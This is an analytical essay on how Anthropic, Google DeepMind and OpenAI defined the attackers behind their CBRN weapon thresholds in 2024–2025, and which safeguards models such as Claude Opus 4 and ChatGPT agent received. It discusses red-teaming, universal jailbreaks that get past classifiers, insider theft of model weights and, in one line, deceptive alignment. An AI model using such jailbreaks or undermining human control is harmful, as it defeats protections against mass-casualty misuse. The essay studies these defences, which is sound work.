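Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards for both deployment and security, but had not yet worked out what they would be. It promised to describe them in a later version of the policy, before it trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. Anthropic indicated how strong they would be only in the policy's section on AI research, where it wrote that ASL-4 security would protect against theft by "state-level adversaries".

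Anthropic wrote in the change log that the update was meant to clarify which capabilities would need more than ASL-3. On its web page for policy updates, it called the changes "minor". The table groups the reasons by source.

| Change | Reason in the policy body | Reason in the change log |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.0: people with basic technical backgrounds | many more people could cause such damage, and defences may not improve to match | none |
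| Version 2.1: moderately resourced state programs | none | to clarify what needs more than ASL-3, with no reason for choosing states |

Anthropic could not have reused its argument about the number of potential attackers for CBRN-4, because there are few state programs. It probably chose state programs because they could cause far more harm per attack, but it did not put this reason in writing.

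The next model probably affected the timing. Version 1.0 had committed Anthropic to defining ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, and in February the company had warned that ASL-3 might be close. Version 2.1 added a threshold above CBRN-3 but dropped the general commitment to define each level before reaching the one below. Anthropic explained that capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

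### Experts and well-funded groups

The two thresholds left a wide gap between a science graduate and a government weapons program.

| Attacker | CBRN-3 | CBRN-4 |
|---|---|---|
| A science graduate | named | not covered |
| A rich group of beginners | covered, since groups count and have funding | not covered |
| A specialist working alone | excluded, because of existing expertise | not covered |
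| A non-state group that employs biologists with doctorates | excluded, for the same reason | not named, but fits the skill test in the appendix |
| A moderately resourced state program | excluded | named |
| A leading state program | excluded | not named |

The clearest omission from Anthropic's wording is the specialist working alone. OpenAI thought o1 could help experts but not enable non-experts. A model like that would have stayed at ASL-2 under Anthropic's wording, just as o1 avoided new obligations under OpenAI's.

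Whether the policy covers a non-state group with its own scientists depends on which part one reads. The main text of CBRN-4 refers to states, but the test in the appendix refers to a team with a certain level of skill, and who employs the team makes no technical difference to the test. A model that could raise a state's junior biologists to world-class level could do the same for a wealthy terrorist group's. The appendix therefore covers such a group by implication, but only if the model provides that very large improvement.

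The rules on theft made this ambiguity more important. Anthropic did not require ASL-3 security to stop about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. After March 2025, the CBRN threshold for that testing was CBRN-4, which did not name those groups.

Other parts of the policy reduced the gap somewhat. For each threshold, staff had to argue that they had not overlooked any threat that posed substantial risk, which could have led them to consider lone experts. Several tests also compared the model with specialists, so a model that was very useful to experts would probably do well on them and make CBRN-3 hard to rule out. Once ASL-3 safeguards were in place, they would apply to experts as well as beginners. But this protection depended on tests that Anthropic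 could change, and the definition itself did not ensure that help to experts would lead to stronger safeguards.

Anthropic replaced CBRN-4 in 2026. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, the new threshold concerns "a well-resourced team", which no longer has to belong to a state.

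## Google DeepMind and OpenAI narrow their triggers to weaker attackers, February to April 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI cut back their thresholds for experts around the time that Anthropic added a threshold for state programs. Google DeepMind dropped its expert threshold in February 2025, and in April OpenAI limited its own to threats that were novel and highly dangerous.

### Google DeepMind: one level in place of two

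Version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 4 February 2025, has a single weapons threshold, "CBRN uplift 1". A model reaches this threshold if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", giving that actor a "substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". Google DeepMind had previously used separate levels for amateurs and experts, both covering only biology.

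| Variable | Amateur level, May 2024 | Expert level, May 2024 | CBRN uplift 1, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | "a non-expert" | "an expert (i.e. PhD or above)" | no skill level |
| Money and staff | no limit | no limit | "low-resourced" |
| Weapon | known, biological | novel, biological | any CBRN weapon, known or novel |
| Harm | "severe harm" | "an incident of high severity" | "a mass casualty event" |
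| Help | "significantly enabling" someone to develop the threat | the same | "significantly assist" with scientific protocols |
| Baseline | "other means" | none | no generative AI |

Two of these changes are easy to explain. Google DeepMind had already named chemical, radiological and nuclear risks as candidates for a later version. The new baseline excludes rival chatbots, which settles whether "other means" included them. The threshold probably requires greater harm than before, since an attack can be severe without causing mass casualties, and this would make the threshold harder to reach.

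The change of actor is harder to interpret, because the company did not define "low-resourced". The word describes an attacker's resources but not their training. Taken literally, it means that a biologist with a doctorate and little money now counts, whatever the weapon. In 2024, a model that helped her with a known weapon would have reached neither level. A well-funded team of scientists working on a novel weapon no longer counts, and neither does a rich group of amateurs. Google DeepMind may have used the word loosely to mean amateurs, which is how the Frontier Model Forum read it three months later.

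### No published reason for dropping the expert level

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists three key updates, none of which concerns the attacker in the weapons thresholds. The company recommended a security level for each threshold, adopted a more consistent procedure for deployment safeguards, and set out an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

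In footnotes to the framework, Google DeepMind explained why it had removed a threshold for autonomous models and why it had replaced its graded deployment safeguards with a single process. It included no footnote on the expert level. Near the end, Google DeepMind (2025) mentioned having "updated our CCLs and underlying threat models from version 1.0" but did not describe how. The company therefore published no reason for removing one of its two biological thresholds. It also did not withdraw its earlier argument for that threshold, that experts might enhance the few agents capable of exceptional harm.

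One possible reason is that Google DeepMind thought the expert level redundant. It defines a CCL as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. If every model that could help experts had already reached the level for weaker attackers, a second level would give no earlier warning. But only two months before, OpenAI had reported that o1 helped experts and, in its view, did not enable non-experts. That finding concerned known threats and may not hold for novel ones, but it is a reason not to assume that models help weaker attackers first.

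Google DeepMind may also have meant to add a higher level later. The "1" in the name leaves room for one, and the company wrote that future versions might include "higher CCLs within existing domains".

The deletion seems to have had no immediate effect on any model. Google DeepMind said it had used the framework to evaluate Gemini 2.0, but gave no results in the announcement. The expert level had existed for less than nine months, and apparently no model had been publicly rated against it.

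### How the actor definition affected security

Version 2.0 was the first to match each threshold to a security level on RAND's scale. For CBRN uplift 1, Google DeepMind recommended SL2, one level below SL3, which is for cybercrime syndicates and insiders. It accepted that a leak of the weights "could be highly damaging", but reasoned that "low-resourced actors are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat".

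Google DeepMind still uses a version of this argument, and in 2025 its whole case for a modest security level depended on it. It recommended SL2 for its cyberattack thresholds too, but gave another reason there, which was that better models might also help defenders. It recommended SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that fully automate it.

The argument about theft would have been much less convincing for the old expert level, because a team able to develop a novel weapon may also be able to pay for a break-in. Dropping that level meant Google DeepMind did not have to recommend security for a model such a team would want, though nothing it published suggests that this was the motive.

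Google DeepMind also made the recommendation conditional, saying it might adjust the levels if a model was no more capable than widely available ones that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweighed the dangers. It presented the levels as advice to the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on what other developers did. A later essay, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, described Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 as "totally credible" but the level as inadequate to prevent misuse of the models available by then.

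### OpenAI: where each clause of the beta went

OpenAI published version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025, shortly before it released its o3 model. The 2023 beta had six conditions for the levels above Low, each with its own combination of attacker and threat. The table shows what happened to each condition in version 2.

| Whom the model helps, and with what | Beta | Version 2 | Effect on OpenAI's obligations |
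|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, known threats | Medium | below High | none |
| Experts, novel threats that are not highly dangerous | High | below High | no longer has to add safeguards before release or strengthen security |
| People with basic training, known biological or chemical threats | High | High | still has to do both |
| Experts, highly dangerous novel threats | Critical | Critical | still needs safeguards during development |
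| People with no training, known threats | Critical | High | needs security during development, but misuse safeguards only before release |
| No human needed, once the model has tools and equipment | Critical, for any CBRN threat | Critical, for biological threats | a chemical threat no longer makes a model Critical |

The fifth row is an inference, because Version 2 has no clause about people without training. A model that could help them create a known threat could almost certainly help people with some training too, so it would reach High.

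No row in the table became stricter, except possibly the one on basic training, where OpenAI added a baseline. OpenAI hardly changed its definition of people with basic training, but it dropped the example of an introductory biology course and introduced the word "novice".

OpenAI described twelve changes in the log for version 2 but did not mention there that it had moved particular attackers between levels. The log's general definitions of the two remaining levels explain some of the moves. High covers existing risks and Critical covers a "qualitatively new threat vector", so help with known threats cannot make a model Critical, however little training its users have.

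The definitions don't clearly cover an expert who develops a minor novel threat. The threat is new, so it isn't an existing risk under High, but it isn't dangerous enough for Critical. In the beta, OpenAI had treated such threats as an early warning of worse ones, and it did not say why it no longer needed that warning. A model that could help an expert in this way might still reach High by also helping novices with known threats, but the framework doesn't guarantee it.

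Version 2's criteria for choosing which risks to track suggest why OpenAI may have cared less about experts. OpenAI tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A harm is net new if it was not possible without frontier AI, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". By this definition, a novice making a known weapon would be new, whereas some experts could already make one before frontier AI existed. This is only a guess at OpenAI's reasoning, because it uses the criteria to choose which areas to track, not to rank the attackers within an area. The mention of cost also complicates the guess, since a model might make an expert's work much cheaper.

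OpenAI did not explain why it chose the tools of 2021 as the baseline for High. The criterion contrasts tools available "as of 2021" with access to frontier AI, so the year probably stands for the world before modern chatbots. Because the baseline is fixed, a rival's model cannot lower the rating of an OpenAI model. However, OpenAI may relax its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would first have to judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

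### The end of Medium

OpenAI said it removed Low and Medium because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the result as two clear thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments".

OpenAI had described o1 as a model that gives experts useful help with known biological threats but does not enable novices to make them. Such a model was Medium under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a rating that brought no new obligation.

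Under version 2, the same model falls short of High because novices still cannot make the threat with its help. It falls short of Critical because the threat isn't novel and the model cannot do the work alone. It therefore loses its earlier label and has no rating above the minimum. OpenAI can release it without adding safeguards, as it could before.

OpenAI's explanation thus accurately describes its rules, at least for this model. In practice, Medium had made some difference, since OpenAI had cited the rise to Medium as a reason for filtering o1's training data and stepping up monitoring. It can still take such steps early, because it says in version 2 that it will start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. But the public lost a simple sign that a model had begun to help experts. OpenAI still promised to publish its evaluations and the reasons for each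 major release, so a careful reader might work out from the scores whether a model had reached that point.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, regretted that OpenAI had removed the lower levels. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he conceded that they could be called non-functional, since every decent model would by now be at least Medium and everyone had agreed that Medium models could be released. But he had found the four-level scale useful for comparing models, and had used it to place GPT-4 Turbo between Low and Medium for CBRN. He also thought that having a Medium level encouraged people to ask how dangerous Medium was.

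In the beta, safeguards also had to bring a High model down to Medium before OpenAI could release it. OpenAI had planned to check this by rerunning the same tests with the safeguards on. In version 2 it called that approach "flawed" and promised to assess each safeguard separately. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, agreed in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the old method was "totally inadequate". A safeguarded model will usually score low because it refuses direct questions, but a user with a jailbreak can still get the answers. Once OpenAI stopped scoring models after mitigation, it no longer needed Medium as a target.

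### Radiological and nuclear threats

OpenAI also moved radiological and nuclear threats to a new list of "Research Categories", risks that it studies but has not set thresholds for. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had added both to its framework ten weeks earlier.

OpenAI's reasons mainly concern nuclear weapons. It wrote that building one takes significant expertise, much of it secret, and materials and equipment that are hard to obtain. It also wrote that nobody can fully study the problem without classified information, a limit it had already encountered when testing o1. On radiological weapons, it said only that its nuclear work informs its efforts on these "related but distinct" risks, and that it would prioritize nuclear research because the potential harm is greater.

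Under the beta, a model that enabled someone with basic training to create a radiological threat was rated High. Version 2 gives no level for such a model and does not describe the attacker. OpenAI listed a "potential response" of strengthening safeguards in consultation with the US government. It also said it builds safeguards to stop its models from helping with high-risk questions about these weapons. The change probably made no difference to any model at the time, because o1 had been rated Low for both kinds of threat after mitigation.

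Stein-Perlman had no opinion on the change. thezvi considered biology by far the largest of the four dangers and was content with the new priorities, though he was surprised that OpenAI and the government had not yet found a way to handle the classified information.

OpenAI kept chemical weapons in the framework and said it would build safeguards against them, but would concentrate on biological tests and use the results as indicators for both. A model that was much better at chemistry than at biology could therefore be more dangerous than its rating suggested.

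### Two critics on the new thresholds

The critics disagreed about the biological thresholds. thezvi wrote that OpenAI had "strengthened" them and that the definitions now made more sense. He may have meant that they were clearer, since High now describes one kind of attacker instead of two. If he meant that more models would need safeguards, that is hard to reconcile with the text, because OpenAI had removed the condition about experts with minor novel threats and downgraded the one about people with no training. He discussed neither change, though he did warn readers that the change log was incomplete.

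His main objection to version 2 was that it applies only to dangers OpenAI can name and measure in advance. He had autonomous models and AI persuasion in mind, but the objection also applies to actor definitions. If OpenAI has not described an attacker, no amount of help to that attacker can trigger a safeguard.

Stein-Perlman worried that the definition of High leaves it unclear whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices to make a known threat or 100% of them. In a hypothetical population of a million novices, that is the difference between 100 people and all of them. OpenAI describes the risk behind High as a "significantly increased likelihood and frequency" of attacks by non-state groups, which suggests that the model must help enough people to affect how often attacks happen. OpenAI does not say how many people that is, and its framework leaves the decision to "holistic judgment".

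He was also dissatisfied with the requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. He thought the same requirement would be right for any dangerous ability, and that readers therefore learned nothing from it about High in particular. OpenAI's answer, as far as the framework has one, is a procedure in which staff identify the ways harm could happen, match safeguards to each, and decide how well each safeguard must work.

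OpenAI might cite the number of jailbreaks it has found in earlier products as evidence that its safeguards work. Stein-Perlman doubted that this number could reveal much about how a new model would hold up against a sophisticated team that keeps trying to break it. He suggested that OpenAI might have in mind dangers where it worries about a hundred different teams and can accept a few getting through. That reasoning fits a threshold based on large numbers of novices, but not one where a single successful group could kill millions.

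He also wanted OpenAI to specify which thieves its security should stop, as Anthropic does. OpenAI's list of security practices for High models includes multi-factor authentication and continuous monitoring, but it describes the attackers only as "external and internal adversaries". Version 2 is less informative about this than Google DeepMind's framework, which at least gives a security level on a public scale.

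OpenAI wrote that it treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Stein-Perlman objected that the purpose of testing is to find an upper bound, which requires a safety buffer for abilities that the tests failed to bring out. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds include such a buffer, but OpenAI did not mention one.

Stein-Perlman nevertheless considered biological and chemical misuse "relatively low-stakes", at least for models that a company runs on its own servers and can withdraw, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first and people would notice it. But OpenAI tracks these risks partly because the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy (its fifth criterion), and withdrawing a model after the first successful attack would not undo that harm.

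Both writers doubted that version 2 would bind the company. OpenAI's leaders can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, and thezvi concluded that the document "does not commit OpenAI to anything". He preferred this to a promise the company did not intend to keep.

### Convergence on non-experts

On 12 May 2025, four weeks after OpenAI's revision, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on biological thresholds. It compared the frameworks of six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that they typically included "slight variations on the same core" threshold. In the Forum's summary, a model crosses this threshold if it significantly enables people "with limited scientific expertise" to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. The Forum called this "non-expert uplift" and described an emerging consensus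 around it, based on discussions with its members and with academic and government experts.

The agreement resulted partly from the recent revisions. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had a separate biological threshold for experts, and OpenAI's High threshold had covered experts who developed any novel threat. To find agreement, the Forum also had to interpret Google DeepMind's "low-resourced" as describing expertise, and it left out differences in what the attacker must achieve. Amazon's threshold, for instance, required that a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, while Google DeepMind's required only a substantial increase in ability.

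The Forum is an industry body and was reporting its members' own choice, so its brief is not independent evidence that they chose the right attacker. The brief itself gives a reason to look beyond novices, because a model could make a trained biologist better able to create a highly dangerous new pathogen. The Forum also listed "expert-level scientific reasoning" among the signs that a model may have reached the non-expert threshold. Tests of expert-level ability therefore remained part of the evidence, even where help to experts no longer counted towards the threshold.

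Four of the six companies had additional thresholds in May 2025, and Google DeepMind and Amazon did not. Microsoft's were the most similar to the ones OpenAI had just given up. At Medium, a model gave some help to an expert working on a known threat. At High, it gave meaningful help to an expert working on a novel threat or to someone with a scientific education working on a known one. At Critical, it helped an expert working on a highly dangerous novel threat or greatly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled attacker. OpenAI had stopped using the term "Medium" a month earlier, but Microsoft's framework would still have applied it to a model that helped experts reproduce known threats and did nothing for novices.

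## The first models to trigger safeguards, May to December 2025

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released a model with extra safeguards because the model might help a weak attacker make biological or chemical weapons. None of the companies had found that its model had crossed the relevant threshold, but each added the safeguards because it could not rule this out.

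Precautionary activation lets a company act when tests fail to rule out a risk, without waiting for proof of it. Nobody can safely test whether a beginner could make a real weapon with a model's help, so waiting for proof could mean waiting until an attack. The definition of the attacker still determines which risks the company must rule out. Anthropic's lower threshold required confidence that a model would not significantly help science graduates, but it did not require the same confidence about a specialist working alone.

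### Claude Opus 4 and the planning trial

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May. The lower threshold, CBRN-3, still had its October 2024 wording, which covered significant help to "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for the two models that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had definitively passed this threshold. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

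The most direct evidence came from a new round of the planning exercise Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Groups of 8 to 10 people from two contractors, Sepal AI and Mercor, again had up to two days to write their plans. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others could also use an unguarded Claude model and its research tools.

| Group | Average score | Score divided by the internet-only score |
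|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Opus 4's ratio was below the limit of 2.8 that Anthropic had kept from the earlier round, but the company judged the result too close to rule out ASL-3. The small size of the groups supports that judgement. The ratio would have been 2.8 if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, a difference well within the stated margin of 13 points on that average.

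The ratio also depends on Deloitte's grading rubric. After Deloitte updated the rubric, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 to 1.53. If the update had the same proportional effect on Opus 4, its ratio under the old rubric would have been about 3.5, well above the acceptable mark. This estimate is rough because the update may not have affected both models equally.

The trial's evidence for clearing Sonnet 4 was not very strong either. An internet-only average of 15%, also within the margin, would have raised its ratio to 2.8. Anthropic had also tested an earlier version that was probably weaker than the final one. But the company had other evidence for treating the two models differently.

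| Test | Anthropic's mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task, with five attempts | below 50% rules ASL-3 out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task, with five attempts | the same | 72% | 63.5% |
| 33 questions about biological weapons | at least expert level on 27 | better than experts on 17 | better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of multiple-choice questions on laboratory skills | human level on all four | human level on three | close to human level on three |
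| Three days of questioning by Deloitte's experts | no fixed mark | substantially more risk in parts of the process | some improvement, but not enough to increase harm |

Opus 4 passed the upper mark on one of two virology tasks, while Sonnet 4 scored in the uncertain middle range on both. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

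For the 33 questions, Anthropic had data from people at three levels: novices with STEM degrees, intermediates with degrees in the subject, and experts with doctorates in it. The model answered alone, as a stand-in for an "uplifted novice". This is easier than testing real novices, but it assumes that a novice would get the model's best answers and recognise them as correct. Anthropic also considered the scores unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

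Two results gave good reason to doubt that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Every participant in the planning trial made critical errors, and both models gave Deloitte's experts answers that would have caused many attackers to fail. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* asked whether Anthropic's tests supported the decision to activate ASL-3. The tests support the claim Anthropic made, because the results were mixed and the most relevant one was close to the threshold, but they would not support the stronger claim that Opus 4 enables science graduates to make weapons.

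Anthropic had results from people using the model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies in *Human uplift trials* (2025). The comparison listed this trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The precaution seems to have begun as a choice and become an obligation once the results came in, though this is not entirely clear. Anthropic called the decision proactive and wrote that its policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". But the policy required the protections if staff could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to protect its next most advanced model this way even without finding that it had reached a threshold, so that it could prepare and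 improve the safeguards early. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### What ASL-3 protected against

Anthropic expected an attacker to need help over a long period and many conversations, so it did not try to block every isolated fact. Its main new protection was a set of real-time classifiers, planned since version 2.0, that blocked a narrow range of harmful content. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although CBRN-3 also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

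Anthropic also offered to pay people who reported universal jailbreaks, and aimed to fix new jailbreaks within days or weeks. Its testers had already found a few potentially effective ones, and the company said it had remedies for them. Scientific organisations could apply for exemptions from some of the blocking. Anthropic checks an organisation's legitimacy, security and record before granting one, and monitors its use afterwards. These checks would probably keep out most novices, but a malicious scientist at a respectable institution might get through.

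Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed.

### Version 2.2 leaves out insiders

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic put version 2.2 of its policy into effect. This version did not change the weapons thresholds, but it did change a footnote about which thieves ASL-3 security has to stop. The policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", and the new version extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

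Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, as someone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required Anthropic to stop the employees best placed to steal a model, though the company still promised strong controls against employees without such access.

In the change log, Anthropic defended this by arguing that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk.

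The second part of this argument concerns how many people could steal the weights and leaves out those who might then use them. If one employee published the weights, anyone could obtain the model, and Anthropic acknowledged in another footnote that people could probably remove its safeguards easily. Anthropic also could not recall published weights, although it could fix a jailbreak. The argument therefore depends on theft being much less likely than a jailbreak, but Anthropic did not estimate either probability.

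Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic had weakened its own requirement at the last minute so that it could meet it. He also doubted that the change was small, because outsiders do not know how many employees can access the relevant systems.

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" on its policy page. The change log includes the argument about jailbreaks but no explanation of the timing. The policy allows such changes if Anthropic publishes them before they take effect. But a security requirement is less reassuring if the company can relax it a week before it first applies. In Anthropic's favour, requiring two people to authorise access also makes theft by a single insider harder, and the company promised further work on sophisticated insiders.

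### How Anthropic ruled out help to state programs

After applying ASL-3 to Opus 4, Anthropic also had to show that the model did not need ASL-4. The relevant threshold was CBRN-4, which covered substantial help to "moderately resourced state programs". Anthropic concluded from three kinds of test that the model was still far from this threshold.

A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days questioning versions of the model that had no safeguards. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place, but no overall improvement over Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

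The research organisation SecureBio supplied questions on creative biology as a weak indicator of the ability to develop novel weapons. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 0.41, a difference well within the margins of error. The test had no pass mark, but SecureBio expected human experts to score about 0.10. Anthropic counted the result as weak evidence because a series of small improvements could take models past an important point without anyone noticing.

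The models scored clearly below the lower mark on four of six computational biology tasks. On the other two, many answers scored above it, though some of the high scores across the tasks came from finding published results. Anthropic still considered the models far from speeding up this kind of work.

CBRN-4 was about raising a team of biologists to world-class level, but none of these tests involved such a team using the model. The expert's judgement and the creative biology result also relied on comparisons with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so both depended on the earlier conclusion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was safe. Anthropic described its work on this threat as "still preliminary".

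Anthropic also defined the attacker more broadly in its tests than in its policy, and in practice was already checking whether the model could help experts in general. It asked its specialist whether the model would help experts develop novel biological threats, which is closer to OpenAI's Critical threshold than to a threshold for states. Elsewhere in the system card, it described ASL-4 as covering state-level actors "or teams with similar resources". That would include a well-funded private group of scientists, which the main text of the policy did not mention.

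### OpenAI prepares for High

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold. It warned that "people with minimal expertise" might recreate biological threats and that "highly skilled actors" might create bioweapons.

Under the framework, only help to the first group could make a model High, though a reader of the post might think that OpenAI had prepared its High safeguards because of both groups.

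Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected some successors of o3 to reach the High threshold, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). He was worried about people reproducing threats that scientists already know well, not about entirely new weapons.

OpenAI designed its safeguards with novices in mind, training its models to give the public high-level explanations of sensitive biology but leave out the details a novice would need. This protects less well against experts, the second group in OpenAI's warning, because they can do more with a high-level explanation. The company was also preparing separate access for vetted institutions.

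Automated monitors check for suspicious biological requests and can block an answer or send the case to a human reviewer. OpenAI can suspend accounts and, in the worst cases, may contact the police. It had already used early versions of these measures with o3 and other models it rated below High, which gave it time to fix problems in the review process.

OpenAI tested these defences against a much stronger attacker than the novice in its threshold, asking red-teamers to act like a "determined and well-resourced adversary". Few people know both biological weapons and how to defeat AI safeguards, so it paired specialists in each for the most sophisticated tests. Testing against strong attackers makes sense even for a novice threshold, because someone who knows little biology may be good at jailbreaking or may copy a method from someone who is. Heidecke said that even one failure in 100,000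 would be too many.

### ChatGPT agent, July 2025

On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. It was the first product that OpenAI treated as High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described the threshold as helping a novice "to create severe biological harm", while the framework then in force referred to helping novices create known biological or chemical threats. The system card's version sounds more demanding, since a person could create a threat without causing severe harm, but OpenAI probably meant it as a paraphrase.

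Test scores alone do not explain the decision very well. ChatGPT agent performed broadly like o3, which OpenAI had kept below High, although Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that the agent appeared riskier than earlier models on certain tests. OpenAI may have become less willing to accept doubt. It had also spent several months preparing the safeguards, which made it easier to be cautious.

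The product's access to the web made its scores harder to interpret. A model might find an answer online and appear to have worked it out, so OpenAI flagged the tests where it knew or suspected this had happened. The source of an answer matters for the High threshold, though it may not matter to a novice, because High compares the model with the tools of 2021, which included search engines. A model adds less if it only finds what a person could have found anyway.

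OpenAI had SecureBio run its own biological tests and red-teaming, and it offered rewards to people who found ways around the biological safeguards. *Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the company for classifying the product as High without definitive evidence and recommended the approach to other developers.

Some news reports presented the precaution as a finding. Fortune (2025) wrote that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. SiliconANGLE had made a similar mistake in June, when it wrote that the ASL-3 designation meant Claude Opus 4 was "powerful enough to potentially be used" to create bioweapons. The mistake is easy to make because each company uses the same label for a model that has crossed a threshold and a model that might have.

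### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reaches an alert threshold

Google DeepMind has a separate name, the "alert threshold", for the stage at which it is unsure whether a model has reached a CCL. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on 1 August, reported that a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning at once had enough technical knowledge in certain CBRN scenarios to reach this threshold. The company needed further study to decide whether the model had also reached the CCL itself, CBRN uplift 1, which still had its February 2025 wording about a "low-resourced actor".

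Deep Think did better than earlier Gemini models on all the multiple-choice tests that Google DeepMind reported. The company considers the knowledge in such tests necessary but not sufficient for severe harm, so high scores alone don't show that a model could enable such harm. Experts who judged the model's answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics found them often more detailed, and sometimes more accurate, than those of earlier models. External testers covered chemistry, and specialists tried to get dangerous help from the model in longer sessions.

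Google DeepMind concluded that the model provided uplift "in some stages of some harm journeys". It did not publish a score for the alert threshold, and it kept the scenarios secret to prevent misuse. Outsiders therefore could not tell how far the model was above the alert threshold or below the CCL.

The open-ended questions ranged from ones a non-expert might ask to ones that few people without a doctorate and many years of experience could answer. This range reflected skill, whereas the threshold defined the attacker by resources. The company did consider resources in its threat modelling, in which experts identified the steps that would be hardest for a low-resourced actor. It also noted that a real attack would require specialised knowledge and skills as well as restricted tools and materials. It seems to have had in mind someone who lacked both money and expertise.

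Google DeepMind released the model with measures to prevent dangerous answers, monitoring for serious misuse, and limits on abusive accounts. It tested these safeguards against jailbreaks and had written an internal safety case for them, which its framework requires only for a model that has reached the CCL. Anthropic had tightened its security for Opus 4, but Google DeepMind said its own security was already in line with SL2, the level it recommended for this CCL.

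### Later releases in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic applied the same safeguards to most of their leading models for the rest of the year.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August | ASL-3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | August | High, as a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November | ASL-3 |

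OpenAI justified its decision on gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, in almost the same words it had used for ChatGPT agent. It again had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. The precaution now applied to one of the company's main models, not just to a specialised product.

Anthropic extended ASL-3 from its most capable line of models to the middle one. It released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 in May and its successor under ASL-3 four months later. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model of its generation, was the only one in the table without the stronger safeguards. Anthropic considered its risk of helping with CBRN weapons limited.

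For models already under ASL-3, evidence about science graduates no longer made much practical difference, and CBRN-4 became the more important threshold. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* put the tests for ruling out ASL-4 first and listed the ASL-3 tests as "additional".

Anthropic concluded in November that Opus 4.5 had not crossed the CBRN-4 threshold, but wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. The model was approaching or passing the levels that Anthropic had set for ruling the threshold out. In a trial with experts, it helped participants more than earlier models had, and they made fewer critical errors, but the remaining errors would still have made their plans fail.

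Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been in a similar position with CBRN-3 three months before Opus 4. If Anthropic could no longer rule out CBRN-4 for its next model, that model would probably need ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic's policy still did not specify.

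## Google DeepMind moves from skill to resources, September 2025 to 2026

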